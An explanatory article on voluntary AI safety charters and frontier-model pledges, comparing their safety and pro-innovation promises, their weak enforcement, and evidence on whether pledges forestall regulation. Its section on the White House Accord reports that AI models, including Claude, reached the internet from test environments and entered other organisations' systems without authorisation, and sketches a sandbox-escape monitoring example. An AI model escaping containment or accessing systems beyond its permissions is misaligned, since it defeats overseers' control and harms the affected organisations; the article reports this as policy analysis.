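# Voluntary AI safety charters and declarations: what they promise, how their aims conflict, and what can enforce them

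## What is a voluntary AI safety charter?

A voluntary AI safety charter is a public document in which one or more developers of artificial intelligence promise to act in ways that no law requires. Its safety commitments address the harm a powerful AI model could do. For example, a developer may promise to test a model before release, guard it against theft, report what it can do, or keep it off the market. Most charters also contain pro-innovation commitments, which promise benefits or speed, or favour light and flexible regulation over restrictive rules. Charters may also be called accords, declarations, pledges, principles or frameworks, among other names.

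Voluntary AI safety charters took their present form on 21 July 2023, when President Joe Biden brought seven American companies to the White House to announce a shared list of promises. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments have since hosted similar signings in Seoul, New Delhi and Paris. The pace picked up in late 2026, when three prominent documents appeared within ten weeks: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles.

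Anyone deciding how much weight to give a voluntary AI safety charter needs to know how it can promise both safety and fast development, what a company does when the two conflict, and what can hold the company to a promise that isn't law. The two might conflict, for example, when a rival is about to release a stronger model and the company's own model still fails a safety test.

### Who writes charters

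The best-known charters are joint pledges with an outside host. A government or foundation convenes several companies, the parties agree on a text, and executives sign or endorse it. The host brings publicity and some political pressure. At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed one such pledge alongside executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. A host does not need regulatory power. King Charles III convened the meeting in Scotland that led to the Dumfries House Principles, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private policy discussions, steered the talks and published the result.

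Companies also write declarations among themselves, with no host. In February 2026, a group of technology companies launched the Trusted Tech Alliance, whose members adopted common principles on matters such as corporate governance, security and supply chains. Industry bodies are slightly different. Companies work on safety research and standards through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum can produce promises, but membership is not itself a charter.

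A single company can also publish commitments that it says are binding. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a short statement of principles for building AI that could outperform people at most work. Later company documents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are longer and more operational. These two are safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will look for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

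The definition excludes the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, because only governments signed it. It also excludes documents that companies publish to comply with a statute, even when they cover the same ground as voluntary ones. Anthropic has both a compliance document and a voluntary one. Its website describes its Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025, as its means of complying with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and with other regulatory requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic reserves the right for it to go beyond the law or differ from it. The distinction matters because a regulator may be able to act on a promise in the framework but has no such direct power over one in the policy.

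The kinds overlap a good deal in practice. Anthropic publishes a list of its safety practices and labels each one with the voluntary commitments it relates to. The entry on risk assessment, which includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and testing by outside bodies, has four labels: a code of conduct from the G7 group of governments, two separate pledges from the Seoul summit, and the Trusted Tech Alliance. A fourth signature may therefore add little to what a company already does, so counting signatures is a poor way to measure a company's promises.

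### Frontier models, safety frameworks and thresholds

Most of these documents concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field in early 2023 but is now far from the frontier. A charter that applies to "frontier models" therefore covers different systems each year without any change to its text, and it can stop covering an older model that millions of people still use.

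A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a safety framework calls for extra safeguards or a halt. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. Its safety framework names that ability as a threshold, and its staff design a test for it. They might ask volunteers without training in biology to plan the laboratory work, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and have specialists mark the plans. If the two groups do about equally well, the developer releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. If the group with the model does much better, the model has crossed the threshold, and the framework requires more safeguards before release. These may include filters that catch requests for this kind of help and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that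 make up the model. If the developer cannot get those safeguards to work, the framework may call for withholding the model.

Real frameworks contain several such thresholds. As of July 2026, those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields, including AI development. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months explaining its decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying its models.

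The developer in the example picked the danger, wrote the test and decided how large a difference counted as "much better". Because each developer makes these choices itself, two companies can both have a biological-weapons threshold and mean quite different things by it.

This matters for the joint pledges too, because one of them, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, relies on company frameworks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 16 companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, explain how they would avoid breaching them, and publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. The governments in Seoul left each company to choose its own thresholds.

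### The main documents

| Document | Date | Host | Signatories | Content in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | April 2018 | None | OpenAI | Principles for building highly capable AI safely and spreading its benefits |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | US government (Biden) | 7 companies at first, more later | Eight commitments on testing, security, public reporting and beneficial uses |
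| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | UK and South Korea | 16 companies at first, including Chinese and Emirati firms | Set risk thresholds, publish a safety framework, hold back a model whose risks are too high |
| New Delhi company commitments | February 2026 | India | International and Indian developers | Share aggregate data on AI use; test models in more languages and settings |
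| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | US government (Trump) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor, a board committee |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | France | 9 or 10 companies, with governments | Common evaluation of frontier models, clearer accountability, incident reporting |
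| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | King Charles III and the Ditchley Foundation | No list | Ten principles for AI that serves people |

The table simplifies several of these entries. Eight more companies joined the 2023 commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, does not list the signatories, so readers have to find out who promised what from separate announcements.

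The White House Accord has two names. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), an Indian news-agency report that quotes it at length. The more common name follows Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord is two pages long, including signatures, and Trump released it on his social network, Truth Social.

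Governments have published different lists of the Paris Call's signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil society bodies. The Dutch list has nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which are missing from the Canadian list of six. The differences are probably due to timing, since the Canadian government noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements.

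The Dumfries House Principles barely fit the definition of a charter. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, counted ten principles and named Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI among those who helped to write them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) adds participants from Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies took part in the discussion, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reported that the principles carry no list of signatories. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, publicly welcomed the principles on the company's behalf, but it is hard to say exactly what this endorsement commits OpenAI to do. The principles are the weakest case in the table, but they belong there because leading developers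 helped to write them and have used them to describe their own responsibilities.

The documents' signatories also differ more than their similar language suggests. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in Washington but are on neither Paris list, while Microsoft signed in Paris but not in Washington. Amazon, one of the seven original signatories of 2023, signed neither. No document of late 2026 covers all the leading American developers, let alone the Chinese ones.

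### What "non-binding" means

Trump told reporters that the White House Accord was "morally binding". Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump wants AI firms to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The other documents in the table also create no new regulatory requirements, whatever their tone.

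Because a charter is voluntary, there is no agreed penalty for breaking it. Parties to a commercial contract can specify the compensation for a breach, and if they don't, a court can award damages. A company that signs a charter and then skips a promised test owes no fine or compensation under the charter and loses no licence. It may lose customers, staff or political goodwill, but how much it loses depends on how other people react.

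There is also no one with the authority to rule that a signatory has breached a charter. Under the White House Accord, each company engages an external auditor or evaluator, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. The auditor may find that a control does not work, but the accord gives neither the auditor nor the US government any power to declare the company in violation. The Paris Call comes a little closer to outside judgement, since its signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and to do so under those authorities' oversight. Even then, only the national rules could compel a signatory to comply.

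Without an adjudicator, small uncertainties about the text stay unresolved. The French presidency's copy of the Paris Call, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's copy both include "verification" among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not. A treaty would have a designated depositary to keep the authentic text and correct the error. With the Paris Call, a company that disliked verification could cite the Canadian version, and nobody is responsible for correcting the company.

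Signatories can also leave a charter or change what they have promised. No company can rewrite a joint pledge alone, but it can announce that it no longer considers itself a party, or simply stop mentioning the pledge. A company's own safety framework is easier to alter because the company is both author and signatory. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, describes it as a document meant to evolve, and issued a revised version in February 2026. Revision can be sensible, since a test that measured danger well in 2023 may no longer be useful three years later, but it also allows a company to loosen a promise shortly before it would have had to keep it.

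A charter's host can also change. The administration that secured the 2023 commitments left office in January 2025, and the text is now in an archive of the Biden White House website. The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues, a type of provision known as an expiry clause. After the administration left, outsiders had to remember that the companies had said this.

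Signatories of a non-binding charter are still subject to other laws. In the United States, a company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow may commit a deceptive practice, which in consumer law means a material statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A legislature can also turn a promise into a legal duty. The six companies that signed the White House Accord wrote that it might make sense, over time, to codify its four layers of checks in laws or regulations.

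## How do the same documents promise both innovation and safety?

Five joint pledges, from the White House commitments of 2023 to the Dumfries House Principles of 2026, promise both safety and benefits but rarely rank one above the other. Only the Seoul commitments contain a rule under which safety overrides development, and each company decides when that rule applies. In the other texts, companies' freedom to move fast comes more from the wording on which models a promise covers, what counts as "appropriate" and when the promise ends than from broad statements about progress.

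### The promises in each text

The September 2023 version of the White House commitments has eight items under the headings of safety, security and trust. Companies promise to red-team their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. They also promise to guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish each major model's capabilities and limits. In the eighth item, which is listed under "trust" alongside watermarking and public reporting, they promise to build frontier AI "to help address society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

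Some of the other seven items also serve the companies' business interests. Companies promise to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", which they would want to do anyway, since a thief who copied the weights would have the product. They also promise to test whether a model can help hackers, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". This caveat is fair, because attackers and defenders use the same skills to find vulnerabilities, but it also means a company can find a dangerous ability, keep it in the product and still honour the commitment.

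The Seoul commitments of May 2024 make the strongest written promise. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quoted the signatories' promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. The same companies promised to use frontier AI on "the world's greatest challenges", which is almost the wording of 2023. If a model that could speed up cancer research also crossed a threshold, and no safeguard worked, the company would have to halt it. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, since the signatories added that their approaches "may evolve in the future".

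The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with a different matter, which is whether a company's safety controls work. Mascellino set out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into technical systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
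2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the people in the first three layers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose a company tests a new model in a sealed computer environment, with an alarm that sounds if the model reaches the internet. The alarm belongs to the first layer. The internal team might stage an escape to check that the alarm goes off. An external auditor might discover that engineers routinely mute it, and the board committee would then have to make sure they stop. The four layers are well suited to catching a broken alarm, but they give less guidance if the alarm works and the model keeps escaping.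 The company should fix the problem, but the board can choose whether to do that by delaying the release for months or by adding a second alarm.

Three of the six signatories had reported that models reached beyond their test environments, and Mascellino linked the wording on hacking to these incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The other two companies were Meta and OpenAI.

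The accord's own pro-innovation wording is brief and general. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quoted a pledge to take steps "to build a positive future". Most of the enthusiasm for speed came from Trump, the host. On the day of the signing, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and promised that the government would not limit its development, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

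When Trump called the accord "morally binding", he also told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee it. A moral obligation depends on someone noticing a breach and caring about it. The accord had no timetable at first, but the White House's AI task force has since set deadlines for the four layers, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

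The Paris Call is the most detailed of the three documents of late 2026, and its signatories combine the two aims within single sentences. They describe AI as an unprecedented driver of "economic, scientific, and social progress", and want to protect citizens "while also fostering an environment conducive to research, innovation" and adoption. On safety, in the copy published by Government.nl, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to install "fail-safe mechanisms" that can halt any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff.

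In the Paris Call, developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms. They only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so its developer cannot stop users from altering it. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish such models and Hugging Face distributes them, so a firm promise would have been a far greater burden on these three signatories than on Anthropic. That may be why the clause doesn't commit developers to any specific action.

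The Dumfries House Principles are the most general. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists their ten headings. The first is that AI is "an essential engine of human progress" and the second is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". The other eight cover AI's service to people and the environment, accountability for power, human accountability where the stakes are highest, the physical as well as the digital world, safe and honest design, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and education.

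A company could agree with all ten headings without having to change anything it does. Prudence is common sense, but the heading does not specify a test to run or a model to withhold. The notes on "practical implications" under each principle are more specific. According to Thesis9, relaying a report by Politico, one note says people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. That would constrain both the product and the businesses and public bodies that use it.

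### What the pro-innovation wording does

The promises of benefits do little to weaken the safety commitments. A company can work on cancer detection and also red-team its models, and nobody is likely to cite the eighth commitment of 2023 as a reason for skipping a test. Scope limits, qualifiers and wording about future law matter more because they affect how much a company has to do.

| Document | Promise of benefits | Scope | Room for judgement | Future law |
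|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (September 2023) | AI for "society's greatest challenges" | For model-specific promises, only models stronger than the company's own best | "As appropriate" | Commitments last until regulation covers the same issues |
| Seoul commitments | AI for "the world's greatest challenges" | Frontier models, from before training to deployment | Approaches "may evolve" | No expiry clause |
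| White House Accord | Steps "to build a positive future" | Frontier models, in training and deployment | Controls must be "robust" | It "may make sense" to codify the steps |
| Paris Call | AI as a driver of progress | Frontier models, including internal use for shutdown mechanisms | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Calls for a "predictable regulatory framework" |
| Dumfries House Principles | AI as an "engine of human progress" | AI in the physical and digital worlds | General principles | Host disclaims any aim to "prescribe a regulatory system" |

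### Which models the promises cover

The scope of the 2023 commitments changed within two months. In July, commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry's most advanced models at the time, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The September text covered models more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

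The revised wording suited the new signatories. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, few of which were competing to build the strongest general-purpose model. Under the July wording, a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could have signed, released a better model that still trailed GPT-4, and had no obligation to red-team it under the first commitment. The September wording covers the improved model. The revision was therefore stricter for companies behind the leaders but made little difference to those already at the frontier.

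Both versions leave out a model that is weaker "overall" but unusually good at one dangerous task, such as designing toxins. They also leave out a smaller, cheaper version of a company's best model, even if far more people use it. "Current" could mean the company's best model on the day of signing or on the day of each new release. It is also unclear whether the first seven companies adopted the September wording or are still on the July version.

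Another limit is scope, where the later texts are clearly better. In 2023, companies promised to red-team "major public releases", so the commitment didn't cover models that a company kept for its own staff. But a company can use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it, and the incidents behind the accord's hacking clause happened during testing. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before and during training as well as at deployment, and the Paris signatories agreed to have a way to shut down models in internal use.

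### Who decides what is appropriate

Qualifiers are harder to define than scope limits, which at least provide a standard to measure against. The 2023 signatories promised to engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", and to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities to the extent that it is "responsible" to do so. The White House Accord describes internal controls as "robust", a word each company can interpret for itself. Some experts complained to Rugaber and his co-authors that the accord's language was vague and broad.

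Some of these qualifiers have good reasons behind them. If a laboratory finds that its model can help someone make a nerve agent, it should not publish the prompts that produced that help. A company should therefore not promise to publish every test result, because it would have to break that promise.

The Seoul exception is more troubling because it also protects commercial secrets. Signatories promised public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company therefore weighs its own trade secrets against the public's interest in knowing, and only the company has seen the information in question. ITPro noted that the companies also agreed to share more detailed information with governments. This is a partial remedy because a government could object if a company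 withheld too much from the public, though the public would not know what information was in dispute.

### What the texts contain about future law

None of the five texts appears to oppose restrictive rules outright. The 2023 commitments are instead described in their opening paragraph as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and their expiry clause assumes that regulation on "substantially the same issues" will come.

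The expiry clause is pro-innovation because it spares companies from following two sets of rules on the same matter. It also leaves the public with the commitments until regulations arrive. But it is unclear when the clause takes effect. A single state's law on frontier models might count as "regulations", or only a federal law might. A law on reporting might end just the reporting commitment or all eight. A company that wanted to be free of the commitments could choose the reading that released it earliest. Since the clause states only what companies "intend", a company might even be able to drop the commitments before any regulations arrive.

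The accord's signatories wrote that codifying the four layers "may make sense". Their promise would then become the basis for law, whereas the 2023 promise was to end once law arrived. The accord is more open to regulation in one way, since it accepts that the four layers could become compulsory, but codifying them would also give the companies a head start in deciding what the law requires. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relayed reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had conceived the accord and circulated the draft. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gathered support for it among the other guests, and Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text.

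The Paris signatories go furthest towards regulation. They promise strict compliance with national safety standards and call for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Such a framework also supports innovation. Companies want predictable rules when they plan billion-dollar training runs, and the governments agreed that laws should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage partly to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". But predictable rules can still be strict, such as a tight limit on dangerous capabilities announced years in advance.

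The Dumfries House Principles leave open how to reconcile innovation with safety. The Ditchley Foundation described their purpose as framing human values and limits that people can use to judge their choices.

The hostility to regulation around some of these documents comes mostly from the people who present them. On 29 September, Trump rejected calls for "guardrails" hours before publishing an accord that raises the possibility of codification. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the event to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard. Both are reasonable accounts of American policy at the time, but a future Congress that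 wanted to make the four layers compulsory could quote the signatories in support.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Zuckerberg told reporters that the idea was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed it, Stan reported. Those involved also disagreed about what it had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent advocate of slower development, called it only "a start", according to Basu, and told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

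According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, a different group stayed out in Paris: China, the United States, Google and Meta. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. Chief executives or other leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined by video.

The reasons for staying out are guesses based on the texts. Microsoft probably didn't refuse the accord because of outside evaluation, since it accepted a version of that in Paris six weeks later. Google and Meta accepted external auditors in Washington, so their absence from Paris probably has some other cause as well. They may have objected to the Paris promise to follow national safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, which has no counterpart in the accord's four layers. Trump's general opposition to limits on AI is an obvious possible reason for the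 US government's absence. A scheduling problem or a dislike of the host could explain an absence just as well.

Sources disagree about whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, described Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) described the principles as guidelines "developed with" the companies, which fits the Ditchley Foundation's own account better.

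### Does safety earn trust, or does each company choose?

At the White House signing, Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." The argument is that people will not adopt a technology they fear, and communities will not accept the data centres it runs on, so a company that wants to grow has its own reasons to be safe. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg also stressed the need for public confidence that AI works as intended.

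The pledges themselves use the same reasoning. The 2023 text describes red-teaming as "essential for building successful products, ensuring public confidence in AI" and protecting national security. The Paris Call presents independent evaluation as a way to "foster the necessary trust among all stakeholders and enable wider adoption". In an interview with Rugaber and colleagues, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, added in support of the accord that innovation includes better methods of making models safe, so giving developers latitude can help safety too.

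A less generous reading is that such wording lets each signatory choose which promise prevails. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The difficulty for Huang's argument is that one company's caution may benefit its rivals. A developer that delays a model for safety's sake bears all the losses from the delay, but some of the public trust it earns goes to the whole industry, including the rival that did not wait.

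The Paris Call's clause on outside testing illustrates the difference between the two readings. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has finished a powerful model might ask an outside laboratory to test it. The laboratory might want six weeks, when a rival will release a comparable model in three.

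If Huang is right, the developer should consider waiting, because a thorough outside test will make customers more willing to rely on the model. Some customers would pay for that, such as a bank that needs to satisfy its own regulator. Others would take the rival's model in the fourth week. The trust argument gives the developer a reason to test, but not a way to decide how much testing is worth the lost sales.

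The clause doesn't settle how much time the laboratory should get either. The developer can give it three weeks and say this was appropriate. If it gave outside testers three weeks last time, it can also point to its "existing practices". The promise to disclose known risks has no such qualifier and looks firmer, but it covers only risks that have been found. A laboratory will probably find fewer risks in three weeks than in six, which leaves the developer with fewer to disclose.

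The developer is not entirely free. It could hardly claim that refusing all outside testing was proportionate to the risk if it knew the model could help make a biological weapon. And if a national authority set a six-week standard, the developer's separate promise of strict compliance would apply. But in the ordinary case, the danger is uncertain, no authority has set a standard and a rival is three weeks from release. The Paris wording then leaves the decision to the developer, so the second reading describes the clause better, even if Huang is right about why companies want to be trusted.

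## Does signing a charter keep regulation away?

A company that wants to decide for itself how much testing is enough has a reason to prefer a charter to a law. Critics suspect that companies sign charters to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. The record on AI partly supports them, since several signatories have lobbied against a law that overlapped with their own pledges. But three American states passed frontier AI laws anyway, and there is little direct evidence that a pledge has stopped any bill.

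### The forestalling model

The best-known economic version of the argument comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, who studied pollution. In a 1998 working version of the article, they describe an industry whose firms can clean up voluntarily before anyone campaigns for a law. The model has three stages:

1. The firms choose how much to cut their pollution. They may choose not to cut it at all.
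2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law, which costs them time and money. If they go ahead, both sides lobby, and the strength of the law depends on how hard each side pushes.
3. The firms make and sell their products under whatever limits they now face.

The firms can work out in advance how large a voluntary cut would keep consumers from campaigning for a law. Consumers have to pay for a campaign even if they win, so they will settle for a somewhat smaller cut than the law would bring. The firms therefore profit by making the voluntary cut before a campaign starts.

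The size of the offer depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If organising is very hard, the firms have nothing to fear and offer nothing. As it gets easier, they have to offer more. If it gets easy enough, keeping the public quiet may take such a large offer that the firms would rather fight.

The model also explains why a company might restrain itself voluntarily and lobby against regulation at the same time. A firm that has already cut its pollution finds each further cut more expensive, so it lobbies harder if a campaign for regulation starts anyway. Consumers lobby less because they have less to gain from further cuts.

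As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a law has a 50% chance of passing and would cost an AI developer $100 million in delays and compliance. The developer's expected cost is $50 million. Now suppose that signing a charter and spending $20 million on extra testing would lower the chance of a law to 20%. The expected cost of the law would fall to $20 million, for a total of $40 million, so signing would save $10 million. If the charter lowered the chance only to 40%, the total would be $60 million, and the developer would do better not to sign.

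The developer might do better still by staying out while its rivals sign. If their pledges alone brought the chance of regulation down to 25%, staying out would cost the developer $25 million, compared with $40 million for joining them. Maxwell and colleagues found the same problem in their model, where firms that cannot coordinate forestall laws in fewer circumstances than firms that can. They took this as a reason for antitrust authorities to let industries agree on voluntary restraint. A joint charter with a public signing ceremony may also help, because everyone can see which developers have not signed.

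The model assumes that the voluntary cut is binding, an important assumption that fits AI charters badly. A firm could make a cut binding by building it into its machinery, for example, or by selling an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. Under certain conditions, consumers who then decide not to campaign for a law are better off than if they had. But an AI developer can revise its safety framework a year after a bill fails, which would leave the public without either the law or the original promise.

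Vague wording also makes signing more attractive. If the charter in the example let the developer spend only $2 million on testing, and legislators were just as impressed, the total would fall from $40 million to $22 million.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release was then unregulated in the United States. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to two large conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, which fits the idea that firms clean up when they fear regulation. The comparison accounted for income, population and several other differences between states. Still, a state with many conservationists probably also has more customers and employees who dislike pollution, and firms may have been responding to them.

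### Do pledges reduce support for a law?

Pledges can forestall regulation only if they change how people feel about it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this on voters, activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), and found that fairly modest environmental programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict rules.

In the experiments Malhotra (2019) described, researchers asked people how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described a voluntary alternative and asked again. In different versions of the alternative, companies promised packaging with either 30% or 70% recycled content, and either half or all of the industry took part.

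The number of companies that made a promise mattered more than the strength of the promise. The researchers also ran simulations, in which supporters of regulation won 68% of the time when companies promised nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when the whole industry made a strong one. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may work.

If people respond to AI charters in the same way, a company hoping to avoid a law should care more about getting its rivals to sign than about what the charter requires. Zuckerberg's hope for an industry-wide accord fits this strategy, but it also fits a sincere wish for common standards. The White House Accord did not cover the whole industry, though, and people may be harder to reassure about biological weapons than about food packaging.

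By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of corporate practices such as selling cage-free eggs. Announcements that companies were changing their practices could increase support for laws requiring the same changes, though the effect depended on people's politics. One possible reason is that the announcements alert people to a problem that needs a law.

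The two findings may be compatible. Malhotra and his co-authors asked about laws stricter than the companies' promises, while the second pair of studies asked about laws requiring what the companies already did. A pledge could therefore increase support for a law that copies it and reduce support for one that goes further. For AI, pledges would then make it easier to require companies to publish their safety frameworks, but harder to let a government agency set the thresholds in them.

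### How signatories lobbied on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was an early test of how signatories would respond to a law on the same subject as their pledges. The 2024 bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to test them for catastrophic risks and adopt safeguards. Companies that had signed the White House commitments a year earlier took different sides.

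OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security, and that "a patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation. It listed the White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way and described them as part of an executive order that it had "signed on to", although companies made the commitments three months before Biden issued the order. OpenAI also named three bills in Congress that it supported. As OpenAI described them, they would back a government safety institute, widen access to research resources and fund AI education, so none would have put a safety duty on OpenAI.

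The letter is good evidence that a signatory used its pledge to argue against a law, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI signed, because a company can make a promise sincerely and later find a second use for it. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported that Wiener defended the bill by replying that it would require the laboratories to do what they had already committed to doing.

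Anthropic took the other side in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day, 21 August 2024. It said the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). It noted that the safety plans required by the bill resembled the frameworks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. It also pointed out that under the voluntary system "nothing prevents companies from making misleading statements" about their plans or test results.

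Anthropic helped make the bill less strict before giving Newsom reasons to sign it. It had made its support conditional on a series of amendments, and legislators accepted many of them. The amended bill dropped a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred.

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable for developing AI. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that Meta had launched with IBM, publicly favoured a veto, arguing that the bill would burden open-source development and leave start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems. Its founding members include IBM, Meta and Stability AI, which had all signed the White House commitments. But the alliance had more than 50 member organisations, and its statement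 may not reflect the view of each one.

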